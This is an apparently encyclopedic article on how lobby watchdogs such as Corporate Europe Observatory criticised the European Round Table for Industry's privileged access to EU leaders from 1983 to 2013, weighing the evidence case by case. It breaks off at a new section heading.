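# Corporate Europe Observatory and other watchdogs' criticism of the European Round Table for Industry

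## The Round Table, its critics and their first complaints, 1983 to 1996

The European Round Table for Industry (ERT) is an association of chief executives and chairs from about 60 of Europe's largest industrial and technology companies. It seeks to influence the policy of the European Union (EU) and of national governments. Seventeen industrialists led by Pehr Gyllenhammar of the Swedish carmaker Volvo founded it in April 1983, and for most of its history it was called the European Round Table of Industrialists. Since the early 1990s, campaigners have accused it of setting the EU's agenda through meetings with top politicians that other groups cannot get. Its most persistent critic is Corporate Europe Observatory (the Observatory), a research and campaign group in Brussels that often works with LobbyControl, a German lobby watchdog.

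Such meetings matter because of how the EU makes laws and sets policy. The Commission, its executive, drafts nearly all proposals for laws. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, and the directly elected Parliament amend and adopt them, though the Parliament had far less say in the 1980s than it has now. The European Council, the regular summit of heads of state or government, passes no laws but sets the EU's general direction. Anyone who persuades a prime minister can therefore influence both the summit and that government's ministers, who vote in the Council.

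### A club of chairmen

Membership of the ERT belongs to the person, not the company. The fullest inside account is *Big Business and the European Agenda* (2000) by Keith Richardson, who headed the ERT's staff as secretary-general from 1988 to 1998. In those years nobody could join without a personal recommendation from an existing member. Members could not send substitutes to the twice-yearly plenary sessions, and about two-thirds of them usually came. To fit their schedules, each session consisted of dinner on Sunday evening, perhaps with a prime minister as speaker, then four hours of policy debate on Monday morning and a quick lunch. The members were all men, and none came from banks, insurers or airlines. The ERT also excluded heads of small companies and the European heads of American multinationals, whom members considered unable to commit their firms.

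Richardson had a staff of eight, including the receptionist, and spent somewhat less than two million euros a year. The secretariat is hardly bigger today, with nine people listed on the European Round Table for Industry's *About ERT* page. But headcount understates the organisation's size, because the member companies supply the labour. Each member names an "associate", a senior manager who handles ERT business, and members chair working groups of associates and company experts. Over Richardson's decade, several hundred managers took part in these groups, from chief accountants to heads of personnel.

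Unlike the ERT, BusinessEurope, known in Richardson's day as UNICE, represents national federations of companies and employers. For 2023 it declared 31 full-time lobbyists and costs of €6.0 to 6.5 million, according to LobbyFacts' *BUSINESSEUROPE* entry. Richardson thought its committees gave it great authority on technical matters but made it slow and bland on everything else. The ERT instead picked a few very large themes, such as the single market or transport links, and raised them in person with people too senior to read position papers. In return, Richardson wrote of the ERT's members, "it gave them access."

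He called this agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and projects governments take up, as distinct from lobbying over the wording of a particular law. The ERT's opponents described it the same way. In 1997 Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that the ERT "remains aloof from lobbying on detailed legislation" and instead fills the EU's agenda with big new projects. The political scientist Maria Green Cowles identified the ERT and the EU Committee of the American Chamber of Commerce as the two major big-business organisations that could set the agenda across industries.

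The two activities always overlapped somewhat. Richardson counted it a success that the ERT had helped to block draft legislation, the European Company Statute, in its original form. The Observatory noted that the ERT sat on the official Motorway Working Group, which drew up a list of specific roads. Still, the distinction matters for testing the critics' claims. A lobbyist's amendment can be compared with the final law, but it is much harder to show that one group put a theme like "competitiveness" on the agenda, because such themes have many sources.

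### Who invited whom

According to the ERT, 17 business leaders came together because they believed in European cooperation. Richardson adds that the European economy was floundering, and that two European Commissioners, Étienne Davignon and François-Xavier Ortoli, kept asking whom to approach when they wanted to talk to European industry. The founders meant the ERT to be part of the answer.

Commission officials also assembled groups of executives themselves to get advice. *Business Forums and Industrial Policy* (Salén and Ballor, 2026) traces a series of these "business forums" through the files of Davignon's private office. Ortoli and a fellow Commissioner, Altiero Spinelli, had brought together the carmakers' technical directors as early as 1970. After the joint organisation for commerce and distribution broke up, the Commission eventually created its own committee in 1981 to have somebody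 to consult.

The forum that led most directly to the ERT dealt with computers and chips. In 1979 Davignon approached the heads of firms such as Siemens, Philips and Olivetti. Jacques Maisonrouge, president of IBM Europe, suggested the Business Roundtable in the United States as a model, but IBM got no seat because the European firms vehemently opposed its dominance. By early 1980 the chief executives of the Community's twelve largest high-tech companies were meeting regularly in a group chaired by Davignon that became known as the "Big 12 Roundtable". Its talks led to ESPRIT, a research programme that split the cost of joint projects equally between the Commission and the companies. The twelve companies submitted 27 proposals to an open tender, and the 21 that were shortlisted accounted for more than 70% of the budget.

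In early 1982 a Commission official wrote that cooperation "of the 'roundtable' type" should start in other sectors too. Davignon met Gyllenhammar several times that year, and the ERT was founded in 1983.

The Commission was recruiting industrialists as allies, which fits badly with a picture of outsiders pressing on a reluctant state. It had few staff and knew too little about the industries it hoped to help, and committees of the European Parliament had criticised it for failing to consult the computer makers' associations. Germany and France had attacked its earlier technology plans as competition for their own. The Commission therefore needed executives who could carry its case to national capitals, and Olivetti offered advice on how to approach the Italian research minister. Richardson, describing the same arrangement a few years later from the ERT's side, says that Jacques Delors, Commission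 President from 1985, wanted industrialists to supply him with arguments against governments that were slow to act on the single market.

The archival evidence is much stronger for the Big 12 than for the ERT. Salén and Ballor rely on earlier research by Cowles for the meetings with Gyllenhammar, and they do not show that Davignon chose the seventeen founders. An invitation from the Commission also does not make the access fair. Davignon himself insisted at a meeting in March 1982 that the Commission's relationship with the twelve could not exclude universities and other firms. Salén and Ballor conclude that the Commission gave up equitable policymaking in return for the expertise of a few large companies. Davignon later became chairman of the Belgian holding company Société Générale de Belgique, joined the ERT and led its working group on trade. Complaints about privileged access, meaning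 meetings with top decision-makers that other interests rarely or never get, are therefore at least as much about the Commission as about the industrialists.

### Roads, and then democracy

The ERT's first organised critics were environmental activists, whose concern about roads led them to the group. In 1984 the ERT had published *Missing Links*, a report calling for better transport connections between European countries, and by the early 1990s the European Community planned 12,000 kilometres of new motorway. In 1993 ASEED Europe, an activist group in Amsterdam, responded with a paper called *Misshaping Europe*, a title that mocked the ERT's *Reshaping Europe* of 1991. Bibliographies list the paper under ASEED's name alone, but Ann Doherty and Olivier Hoedeman probably contributed to it, since they published an article with the same title in *The Ecologist* in the summer of 1994. Richardson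 called the paper carefully researched, though he disagreed with nearly all of it.

ASEED argued that more trade within Europe and across the world would mean more traffic and road-building, at the expense of the environment, cultural diversity and developing countries. Part of its evidence came from a Commission task force. According to Greg Muttitt's *European Round Table of Industrialists (ERT)* (1997), the task force reported in 1989 that the single market would bring vast increases in road traffic and emissions, but hardly anybody discussed the finding. This is a serious point against the policy, but it does not show who was responsible for it. Muttitt's article appeared in the magazine of Corporate Watch, a British research group hostile to big business. A survey of Britain's road lobby in the same issue conceded that the lobby "only guides rather than directs policy". According to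 the survey, the British government built roads because it already believed in free trade and thought free trade needed them.

ASEED's other complaint was about democracy. It said that the roughly 5,000 lobbyists in Brussels might now and then change a detail in a directive, but accused the ERT of "setting the agenda for and deciding the content of" Community proposals. It argued that big business enjoyed favours that non-governmental organisations and other interests did not.

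Richardson's own memoir supports much of the claim about access. In ten years the ERT met five successive French prime ministers and two French presidents, and before summits it wrote personally to each head of government. The British were the exception, as 10 Downing Street never received the ERT despite several requests. Judging whether the ERT's access was "undue" requires comparing it with what trade unions or environmental groups got. Outsiders could not easily do that in 1993, because the Commission only began to publish its top-level meetings with lobbyists in late 2014. Access alone also cannot prove the larger claim that the ERT was "deciding the content".

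*Misshaping Europe* also had sections on education and social security, subjects on which critics could draw heavily on the ERT's own words. The Independent reported the launch of the ERT's 1993 paper *Beating the Crisis* as an "all-out attack" on the Social Charter, the Community's declaration of workers' rights. The industrialists wanted lower wage costs, more flexible labour markets and less red tape.

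On 8 December 1993 more than 50 activists from around Europe occupied the ERT's Brussels offices for the day. The activists' report, Earth First! Action Update's *ERT.... We're Shut* (1993), named motorways as the main grievance and described an "invisible thinktank" whose recommendations "mysteriously metamorphose" into Community law. Diplomats who telephoned were told that the citizens of Europe had taken over the offices. Richardson thought the occupiers had hoped for a violent confrontation and that his staff's good humour had prevented one, but nothing in the newsletter suggests such a hope. Although it calls the ERT invisible, the newsletter ends by recommending two ERT reports to anti-road campaigners and giving the address from which to order them; the ERT's reports were public, though its meetings were confidential. In 1994 a second group disrupted a lecture by Richardson at the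 University of Sussex, and this time the police became involved.

Doherty and Hoedeman took the case to a wider readership in the British weekly *New Statesman and Society*. They thought the ERT was piping the tune while the EU followed "like a sedated parade of rats", and they observed that ERT proposals repeatedly appeared in Commission documents for summits. Arguing from such similarities became the critics' standard method, but the history of the Big 12 shows its weakness. If officials and executives were already working out their ideas together, a shared phrase may have started on either side. The similarities are therefore good evidence that the two groups were close, but weak evidence of which one was leading.

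### The Observatory and LobbyControl

Hoedeman helped turn these complaints into a permanent organisation, the Observatory, in the spring of 1997. Its founders also included Belén Balanyá and Erik Wesselius. The founders were helping to organise a counter-summit in Amsterdam, where EU leaders were about to agree a new treaty. Wesselius later told Corporate Watch that they had "stumbled upon" the ERT and wanted people to see corporate influence as a problem for democracy. Their first publication, that May, was "Europe, Inc.", a report on the influence of the ERT and other corporate lobby groups. Doherty later sat on the Observatory's advisory board. The complaints of 1993 and 1994 and those of 1997 come partly from the same few people, so their agreement should not count as independent confirmation.

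*A bird's eye view on 15 years CEO* (2012) describes how Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) works. From the start, its researchers asked the EU institutions for internal papers, which the public now has a right to request under Regulation 1049/2001. When officials refused, the researchers complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies. The Ombudsman ruled in their favour in 2002 in a case about secret papers on a forum of European and American companies, and in 2007 condemned the Commission's practice of blanking out lobbyists' names in documents it released. CEO also launched the Worst EU Lobbying Award in 2005 with LobbyControl and two other groups, and has led guided tours of lobbyists' offices in Brussels, where it moved from Amsterdam in 2009.

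Corporate Europe Observatory gets most of its money from foundations. On its *Who we are* page, it reports €980,178 in grants for 2023 and says it refuses funds from corporations and EU institutions. Its backers for 2024 included the Adessium Foundation (€149,000) and the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570). Some funders have aims close to the group's own. Reset, which gave €70,167, says it wants to stop Big Tech companies profiting from public harm. That is relevant when the Observatory writes about the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. LobbyControl, an association in Cologne, is funded largely by membership dues and donations. The two groups run LobbyFacts, a searchable copy of the Transparency Register, the EU's public register of lobbyists. LobbyFacts also calls for a legally binding register with effective sanctions.

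Most of the Observatory's research staff have the title "researcher and campaigner", and their publications combine research with campaigning. They choose cases that support reform and do not look for cases where industry lost. But anyone can check the documents they obtain, and the Ombudsman, an outside body, has upheld some of their complaints. Richardson's account needs to be read with the same care, because he is defending ten years of his own work.

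Their figures also vary in quality. According to Dataharvest's *Investigating EU lobbying* (2025), a presentation for journalists, lobbyists declare everything in the register except their Parliament badges and their meetings with the Commission. In a joint report with the Observatory, LobbyControl (2026) added up the declarations of 173 companies and associations that each reported at least €1 million, totalling €381.75 million a year. The ERT's most recent declaration, as quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *When industry wish-list becomes policy* (2025), was €400,000 to €499,999, well under that threshold. The Observatory considers this unrealistically low for a body with more than 150 high-level Commission meetings in ten years, and the meeting count is the more reliable figure. Richardson's budget in the 1990s was about four times the declared amount, which gives the Observatory's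 suspicion some support, but a club's budget also pays for hotels and auditors, while the register covers only the cost of lobbying.

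## The case made in "Europe, Inc." and the Round Table's reply, 1997 to 2003

Two works share the name "Europe, Inc." The first is a 72-page report from May 1997, subtitled "Dangerous Liaisons Between EU Institutions and Industry". Ramsay reprinted its summary in *Sources*, a column in the British magazine *Lobster*. The second is a book by Balanyá, Doherty, Hoedeman, Wesselius and a fifth author, Adam Ma'anit, published by Pluto Press in 2000, with a second edition in 2003. Its subtitle, "Regional and Global Restructuring and the Rise of Corporate Power", suggests a wider subject, but at least some of the charge against the ERT was carried over word for word. Röben's *The ERT* quotes an Observatory publication of 2000 as saying that the ERT shaped integration "to the preferences of European transnational corporations". The same words appear in the 1997 report, where the Observatory first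 set out its cases.

"Europe, Inc." described a division of labour in Brussels in which the ERT set the agenda, UNICE worked on the wording of laws, and offshoots of the ERT saw particular projects through. It concluded that together these groups were "by-passing democracy".

To show this, they compared ERT papers with EU papers that came out later, traced which industrialists sat on which official committees, and interviewed Richardson in Brussels on 21 February 1997. Corporate Europe Observatory explained in a footnote that it relied so heavily on that one interview because other ERT representatives, such as Thomas Geer of the steelmaker Krupp, would not answer questions. Richardson is therefore the critics' main witness, and three years later he also wrote the fullest defence. His agreement with the critics is weaker evidence than it looks. Ballor and Pitteloud (2025), in *The rise and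 fall of private advocacy forums*, a study based on business archives, warn that elite groups have every interest in presenting themselves as effective, because doing so attracts members.

### The single market

In January 1985 Wisse Dekker, the head of the Dutch electronics company Philips, presented a plan, "Europe 1990", to remove all obstacles to trade within the Community. Shortly afterwards Delors gave a speech to the European Parliament that, in the Observatory's words, "closely paralleled" Dekker's plan, but with 1992 as the deadline. A few months later Lord Cockfield, the Commissioner in charge, published a White Paper setting out the laws the Commission meant to propose. It became the basis of the Single European Act, the 1986 treaty that committed governments to the single market.

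The Observatory called Dekker the ERT's chairman at the time of the speech. He was then a member and became chairman only in 1988, so the plan had less of the ERT's authority behind it than the report suggests. Later accounts made stronger claims. In December 1997 Wesselius wrote in forum.lu's *Europe Inc* that Dekker's plan "formed the basis for" Cockfield's White Paper. Two years later, a Guardian article said that Dekker, not the Community, had framed the Single European Act. Wesselius also added a quotation from a 1993 television interview, in which Delors called the ERT "one of the main driving forces behind the Single Market", but his source for it was the ERT.

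Richardson gives evidence against Dekker's authorship. In 1984, when Richardson still worked for the tobacco group B.A.T Industries, he and his chairman met Cockfield, who had not yet joined the Commission but was already determined to make the single market happen. They arranged a dinner for senior British industrialists to hear Cockfield's plans, and the industrialists dismissed them as unrealistic. Cockfield, who wrote the White Paper, evidently had the aim before Dekker gave his speech.

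The dates also bear on the Observatory's claim that an "intensive lobbying offensive" lay behind the treaty. The ERT's website, which Wesselius quoted, dated the first meeting of its Internal Market Support Committee to 1 December 1986, after governments had signed the Act. From then on, ERT members met officials of the country holding the Council presidency every six months to press for action. The committee's work is good evidence that the ERT helped hold governments to their timetable, but it began too late to explain why they adopted one.

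Richardson called the single market "the brightest battle-honour on the ERT flag". But he also thought it would perhaps have come about without the ERT, though later and less well, and he noted that the Kangaroo Group, a lobby inside the European Parliament, called just as loudly for open borders. His claim that the ERT sped up the single market is more believable than the critics' claim that the ERT was its author, though neither can be properly tested.

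### Transport and the single currency

The Observatory's evidence on transport went beyond similar wording. In 1991, seven years after *Missing Links*, the Commission presented its motorway plan. Later that year governments wrote a commitment to "Trans-European Networks" of roads, railways, waterways and airports into the Maastricht Treaty. The ERT was one of seven road lobby groups in the Motorway Working Group, and the Commission paid for many of the ERT's activities on transport, including a 1989 study on the need to renew Europe's infrastructure. Before the Edinburgh summit of December 1992, the ERT wrote to heads of government asking for more money. They agreed on a fund of seven billion ecus, the euro's predecessor.

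Wesselius thought the ERT's maps "remarkably similar" to the Commission's. That is weaker evidence than the committee seat or the funding, since any two maps of missing links between the same cities will look alike. Richardson still conceded the main point. He said that officials had elaborated ERT ideas into the networks programme and that *Missing Links* "left an indelible trace on the map of Europe". He also admitted that members' priorities reflected their companies' interests to some extent, citing Fiat and transport as an example. Umberto Agnelli of Fiat answered this concern by saying that some members made infrastructure equipment but all of them used it.

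The history of the ERT's transport institute complicates the claim that industry was in command. The ERT set up the European Centre for Infrastructure Studies in 1993 to carry on this work. In late 1996 the centre evaluated the high-speed railway between Paris, Brussels, Amsterdam and Cologne for the Commission, which used the study as a main source when it told Parliament how many jobs the networks would create. The Commission had in effect paid a lobby's institute for arguments in favour of its own programme. The centre closed in the summer of 1997 because the EU had cut its funding.

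The case on monetary union is weaker, as the Observatory acknowledged. *Reshaping Europe*, published in September 1991, contained a timetable for a single currency that bore a "remarkable similarity" to the one in the Maastricht Treaty a few months later. But governments had been negotiating that treaty since December 1990, and a committee of central bankers under Delors had proposed a three-stage plan in 1989, so the ERT could have been following the negotiations as easily as leading them.

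The report credits most of the groundwork to the Association for the Monetary Union of Europe, which five companies with seats in the ERT had founded in 1987. According to the Penguin Companion to European Union's *Association for the Monetary Union of Europe (AMUE)*, several hundred companies and many major banks supported the association, and any business that shared its aim could join. It was thus much broader than the ERT, which had no banks.

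Richardson's best example is a one-page letter that ERT members meeting in Madrid sent to heads of government in November 1995. It asked, among other things, for an unwavering commitment to launch the currency on 1 January 1999. A month later the EU summit, also in Madrid, "delivered exactly what had been asked for". But the Maastricht Treaty had already set that date as the latest on which the currency could start. The ERT was asking governments to keep a promise, which may have strengthened the resolve of a few but did not put anything on the agenda. Richardson makes a stronger point when he asks whether monetary union would have gone ahead if big business had been lukewarm. He thought divided business opinion in Britain had made it easier for British governments to stay sceptical.

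### The White Paper of 1993

With unemployment rising, heads of government asked the Commission in June 1993 for a White Paper on growth, competitiveness and employment, which Delors presented in December. The Observatory considered it perhaps the most noteworthy example of "cozy collaboration" between the ERT and a Commission President.

The Observatory reported that the ERT was writing *Beating the Crisis* during the autumn and that the two sides regularly exchanged drafts. Delors took part in the ERT's press conference for *Beating the Crisis* a week before he launched the White Paper. At his own launch, he thanked the ERT for its support in preparing it. The Observatory compared the two texts and found them "strikingly uniform" in calling for deregulation, flexible labour markets and investment in transport.

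The two press events took place in public, so reporters could have contradicted the account. The alleged exchange of drafts is more serious, but the Observatory offered no footnote, draft or named witness to support it. Richardson neither confirms nor denies it. He writes that ERT staff "worked in close liaison with the Commission" and that ERT ideas "were evident" in the White Paper. He also writes that the ERT might send its speaking notes to a Commission President before a meeting so that the President could prepare a response. Given how closely they worked, the allegation that they exchanged drafts is probably true.

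If so, the ERT, a private club, could read and comment on a major policy paper while the public had to wait for publication. That would be fair grounds for complaint even if the ERT changed nothing in the paper, provided that trade unions and environmental groups did not get the same chance. The Observatory did not establish whether they did.

But in the same exchange, the ERT may have been fitting its report to Delors's. This possibility is worth taking seriously because Richardson's fundamental rule was that ERT messages "must be acceptable", and he thought a negotiator should find out what the other side wants and adapt his arguments "until they find a ready audience". A report written that way would resemble the Commission's paper even if no official borrowed from the ERT's.

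Both texts could also have drawn on the same sources. National governments contributed to the White Paper, and many economists and finance ministries were recommending flexible labour markets in the recession of 1993. The similarity on transport is almost no evidence of influence that autumn, because the Maastricht Treaty had already committed governments to the networks. The Observatory also wrote that the White Paper made international competitiveness a key objective of EU policy for the first time. At most, the White Paper gave the objective new prominence, since the Single European Act had already named industry's international competitiveness as an aim of Community research policy.

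Dated drafts could settle much of this. A researcher would look for a proposal that appears in an ERT draft, is missing from the Commission's draft of the same week and appears in the Commission's next draft, then check whether any government or other lobby had also asked for it. Neither the Observatory nor Richardson published such evidence.

The researcher would also have to look for differences, which the Observatory did not list. The White Paper favoured a tax on carbon dioxide and energy to help pay for lower charges on labour, but the ERT's environment group firmly rejected that tax. Governments suspended negotiations on it in December 1994, and the Observatory was careful to write that the ERT "cannot be directly implicated". If it had been as careful about the White Paper, it would have claimed only that the Commission treated the ERT as a partner in drafting, and left open how different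 the text would otherwise have been.

### Trade, an advisory group and benchmarking

In September 1993 fourteen ERT members from eight countries had lunch with the French Prime Minister, Édouard Balladur. The Uruguay Round, the negotiations that created the World Trade Organization, had stalled, and the French government was the most reluctant in the EU to settle. The industrialists told Balladur what the consequences of failure would be. Negotiators reached a deal three months later. Richardson asks, "Was this the turning point?", and calls the meeting perhaps the most significant he describes, but later in the same paper he judges the ERT's contribution to the agreement "no doubt small".

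The smaller estimate is safer, because before France accepted the deal it won changes to the terms on farm exports and kept film and television out of the EU's commitments, both of which mattered a great deal to Balladur's voters. Still, the lunch is better evidence than two similar reports, because the participants, the date and the request are all known. It also shows that privileged access meant getting two hours, when it mattered, with the one head of government whose mind had to change.

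Critics and the ERT agree most closely about the Competitiveness Advisory Group. *Beating the Crisis* had proposed a European Competitiveness Council to keep competitiveness at the top of the political agenda. The German Chancellor, Helmut Kohl, wrote personally to the ERT to say this was unacceptable. The ERT changed the format and name in response to his criticisms, and Delors persuaded the Essen summit of December 1994 to adopt the new version, citing the ERT in its support. "The original idea was fundamentally put together by Floris Maljers and me," Richardson told Corporate Europe Observatory. The new Commission President, Jacques Santer, picked the group's thirteen members in 1995. They included Maljers, who ran Unilever, and two other ERT members, Percy Barnevik of the engineering group ABB and David Simon of British Petroleum.

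Both sides name who came up with the idea and agree on how the ERT reworked it and how the summit adopted it, so the ERT's influence does not have to be inferred from similar wording. The episode also shows the limits of that influence, since Kohl could reject the original proposal with one letter, and what survived had only advisory powers.

The Observatory thought the group "effectively" doubled the ERT's voice. In its reports, each published a few weeks before a summit, the group called for more money for transport networks, faster privatisation, wage moderation and a cost-benefit analysis of EU social legislation. The group also included three trade unionists, and Richardson remarked that their signatures gave the reports extra weight. Industry may have used the unions' credibility, as the Observatory believed, or the recommendations may have been moderate enough for union leaders to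 accept. The group's membership list isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, though its minutes might be.

A telecommunications group of February 1994 is a better example of unequal access. The Observatory counted six people from the ERT and none from consumer groups, trade unions or small companies among the twenty members Industry Commissioner Martin Bangemann had appointed. This count compares the access different interests received, which most of the report's evidence does not do.

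Benchmarking is the one case where Richardson credits the ERT with about as much influence as the critics do. It is a business management term for measuring performance against the best that others achieve. In 1996 the ERT published *Benchmarking for Policy-Makers*, which recommended that governments compare their economies in the same way, and held a seminar on the subject with the Commission. Ireland, which then held the Council presidency, took up the idea, and Bangemann set up a working group. According to Richardson, people had told the ERT that governments would never accept benchmarking. He thought its adoption could "surely be traced" to the seminar, and that the EU's later procedures for coordinating employment policy and economic reform were "glorified benchmarking exercises".

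Richardson liked benchmarking because it let governments work towards common goals and still choose their own policies. The Observatory feared that it would make competitiveness the main test in every field and turn political choices into technical ones. It cited the ERT's example of the Netherlands, where the government had compared itself with competitors and responded by cutting taxes and social charges and simplifying regulations. Richardson had also told the Observatory that he valued the pressure of the Maastricht criteria, which limited deficits and debt for countries joining the single currency. Italy, he said, would go through "more reforms in two years than they have in twenty". His enthusiasm supports the critics' suspicion that the comparisons were meant to push governments in one direction. But the spread of benchmarking does not show that it changed policy, since governments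 could publish a poor score and carry on as before.

### Pushing on doors

Richardson's general reply to the critics was that big business employs millions of people, supplies millions more, and has "a right to be heard like any other legitimate actor". Governments and parliaments, he argued, then decide whose arguments make the best sense. He added that ministers wanted to hear from industrialists because trade unions and protectionists were pressing them every day from the other side.

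Richardson barely addresses the difference between a right to be heard and a right to be heard first, or over dinner. He attributes the ERT's access to the quality of its work, quoting a speech in which Santer praised its papers as "mercifully short". Röben takes a middle position. He accepts that the ERT had "substantial power to set the agenda" but considers fears that it shaped integration more than elected leaders did exaggerated, since governments mostly had the last say on new laws. That argument answers the charge that the ERT decided the content of laws, but not the Observatory's main thesis, which concerns which choices reach governments.

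Richardson's policy was never to make claims about the ERT's influence. He would say that if you push on a door and it swings open, you cannot know whether it would have opened anyway, and that other people were pushing too. He admitted that this was "slightly disingenuous" but thought it held some truth, and he added that it is best to choose doors that are not too firmly bolted. That advice weakens the critics' method, because if the ERT picked causes that were likely to win, a list of causes that won will overstate its power.

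The ERT wanted each company to receive one tax assessment for all its business in the EU, but finance ministers refused. The Observatory's report had listed tax harmonisation among ERT demands that "have now become official EU policy". A few weeks later, at the Amsterdam summit of June 1997, Kohl blocked majority voting on tax. Wesselius, in forum.lu, thought industry would be pleased, because Kohl had kept a promise to the German employers. Yet the ERT had asked for as little unanimous voting as possible, and Richardson counts tax reform among its failures. The veto was a victory for the German employers but a defeat for the ERT, which is a problem for any account that treats corporate interests as a single force.

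The Amsterdam Treaty disappointed the ERT in other ways too. Both the ERT and UNICE had lobbied for a plan to give the Commission wider powers in trade negotiations, but the French President, Jacques Chirac, stopped it. Richardson wrote afterwards that the EU looked "like a strong company that is badly managed". The ERT never gained access to Downing Street, and it missed other opportunities. It published no paper on the EU's eastward enlargement until 1999, and its members left talks with trade unions to UNICE, although the unions would have been happy to talk to the ERT.

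### What scholars made of the same evidence

The political scientist Bastiaan van Apeldoorn gave the critics' thesis its most developed academic form. He described the ERT as a place where the heads of Europe's most international companies worked out a common strategy and then promoted it through their access to the EU institutions. In his view, this made it different from both an ordinary lobby and a representative association. He saw shaping the terms of debate as their greatest success, because once governments discussed jobs, taxes and welfare as questions of competitiveness, the ERT did not need to win each argument separately.

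This moves the claim away from authorship, where the Observatory's evidence is weakest, but also makes it harder to refute, since the main sign of such influence is a shared vocabulary with no clear author. Van Apeldoorn's argument is stronger on the alternatives that lost. In the 1980s some ERT members wanted to protect European companies from outside competition, others wanted free trade, and socialists had their own programme. The free traders won inside the ERT, and EU policy moved the same way.

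Ballor and Pitteloud accept that the ERT helped bring about the single market, and they attribute its success to particular circumstances. In the crises of the 1970s, the national business federations had become slow and divided, and UNICE was little better. The ERT was small enough to reach agreement, and the Commission gave it more access than most other elite clubs had, but its members still wanted different things from the single market. The two historians argue that such forums had influence only as long as elected politicians found them useful.

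They still uphold the complaint about fairness, because small companies and labour groups had no similar access to policymakers, while Volvo gained political influence in the Community even though Sweden was not a member. In a 1988 assessment held in the archives they used, the ERT conceded that its real influence was "not always measurable straight away". Such files usually stay closed for thirty years, so the internal evidence stops in the mid-1990s. They conclude from public sources that elite forums have since lost much of their importance, but their examples are mostly gatherings such as Davos and Bilderberg, and they say little about the ERT's later meetings with heads of government.

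## Meetings with heads of government, 2011 to 2023

From about 2011, critics of the ERT used document requests to find out who had proposed a meeting with a political leader and what the industrialists had sent beforehand. Until then they had mostly inferred influence from similar wording. Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission has 15 working days to answer a request and may take 15 more. On the website AsktheEU.org, anyone can read the request and the documents released in response. Requests are faster than company archives that open after thirty years, which are little help to campaigners trying to change a policy while governments are still deciding it.

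The journalist David Cronin, writing in CounterPunch, had obtained the speaking notes of Herman Van Rompuy, President of the European Council, for a dinner with ten ERT business leaders in March 2010. Cronin also quoted a reply to Leif Johansson of Ericsson, then the ERT's chairman, in which an adviser wrote that Van Rompuy "agrees to a great extent with your recommendations". An official's statement of agreement is evidence that comparing texts cannot provide, but it does not show that the ERT persuaded Van Rompuy. In the speaking notes, he called innovation, education and pension reform a "familiar" list that all EU governments already accepted.

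### A test for every law

Corporate Europe Observatory's first big complaint of this period was *The Roundtable goes for full conquest*, published in July 2012. It still relied mainly on a public text, the ERT's January 2012 statement "Creating growth in Europe", which contained a three-part proposal for EU legislation. The article opened with imagined results of the proposal, which correspond roughly to its three parts. It also used documents from the Danish prime minister's office to show that Johansson had visited Helle Thorning-Schmidt in November 2011, shortly before Denmark took over the Council presidency.

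| | The ERT's words | The Observatory's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Existing laws | Find those that "inhibit growth and could be discontinued without affecting fundamental protections" | "all of the EU's environmental legislation being wiped out in one swoop" |
| Laws in progress | An immediate "moratorium on all business-related regulation" with "no proven immediate positive effect on economic growth" | "an effective block on anything that might improve working conditions" |
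| Future laws | An independent body to assess proposals for growth "and, crucially, also for their initial cost for business" | Scrutiny by "people who care about nothing but the interests of business" |

This interpretation goes well beyond the ERT's words on existing laws, because the ERT exempted "fundamental protections". The exemption is vague and leaves open who would decide what counts as fundamental, but it rules out abolishing all environmental law.

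The Observatory was nearly right about laws in progress. Hardly any rule on workplace safety or pollution has an immediate effect on growth, let alone a proven one, and the ERT wanted the halt to include the implementation of laws already passed.

In its third reading, the Observatory guessed that the independent body the ERT asked for would "presumably" consist of people close to business. It could have made a stronger argument from the ERT's proposed test, which counted growth and the cost to companies. The quoted passage doesn't mention benefits to health or the environment, so even neutral economists applying the test would tend to find against regulation. The ERT also wanted the body to screen amendments, which would have involved it in the work of the elected Parliament.

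As a sign that the ideas were catching on, the Observatory cited a Commission plan of November 2011 to exempt small firms from 21 pieces of legislation or give them lighter rules, although the Round Table's members are very large companies. The moratorium was tried in one industry. In March 2012 the industry Commissioner, Antonio Tajani, announced a halt to new laws on cars, but later that month EurActiv (2012) reported that the plan was being quietly shelved. The other two parts did better. In December 2012 the Commission began a programme called REFIT to look for unnecessary costs in existing law, and in 2015 it set up a Regulatory Scrutiny Board, with some members from outside the Commission, to check its impact assessments. Both, however, extended a "better regulation" policy that was already about ten years old, and the British government, among others, was pressing for more of it.

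### Dinner in Berlin

On the evening of 18 March 2013 Angela Merkel, François Hollande and the Commission President, José Manuel Barroso, met 15 members of the ERT at the German Chancellery. Merkel's spokesman had announced the meeting and its topics the Wednesday before, as Business Recorder reported, and the three leaders spoke to the press before the talks, which were held in private over dinner. DW's *Leaders talk euro growth* (2013) quotes Merkel as saying that Europe had to be competitive or its other aims would "not come to pass".

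Corporate Europe Observatory's *Merkel and the dreams of corporate leaders* reported that a document request had produced emails between Merkel's office and Johannes Laitenberger, the head of Barroso's cabinet, and a paper that the ERT had sent to the participants in advance, "Restoring Europe's competitiveness, growth and employment". There were no minutes, and the Observatory remarked that the participants must all have very good memories. The regulation on access to documents applies only to EU institutions, so it gave no right to see any notes that Merkel's or Hollande's staff might have taken.

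The ERT paper is valuable because its demands are specific and its recipients are known. In it, the ERT asked governments to keep "all energy options open, including shale gas and oil", and to shorten redundancy notice and cut severance pay in exchange for training. Workers would clearly lose some protection. The ERT also wanted to tie wages to productivity, international competitiveness and individual performance, which the Observatory called a clear attack on collective bargaining. That description is somewhat too strong, since unions and employers often write productivity into collective agreements, though pay for individual performance does leave them less to bargain over.

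More surprisingly, the emails showed that Merkel had first raised the idea of a meeting with the ERT and Hollande, in a telephone call to Barroso on 25 November 2012. The Observatory, to its credit, published this prominently. It suggested that Merkel wanted the industrialists' help in persuading Hollande, who was sometimes reluctant to accept her labour and spending reforms.

If that is right, the dinner was a case of one government leader using a lobby to press another, more than of a lobby pressing its programme on governments. Structural reform was already on Merkel's agenda, so the ERT did not have to put it there. Davignon had recruited industrialists against hesitant governments in much the same way thirty years earlier. The complaint about privileged access still holds and is arguably stronger, but it applies mainly to the Chancellor, who chose to bring in only one side of an argument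 about wages and job security.

The emails show who proposed the dinner to Barroso, but they do not rule out that the ERT had already suggested something similar to Merkel, whom it had met in September 2011.

### Cromme, Beffa and the pact that lapsed

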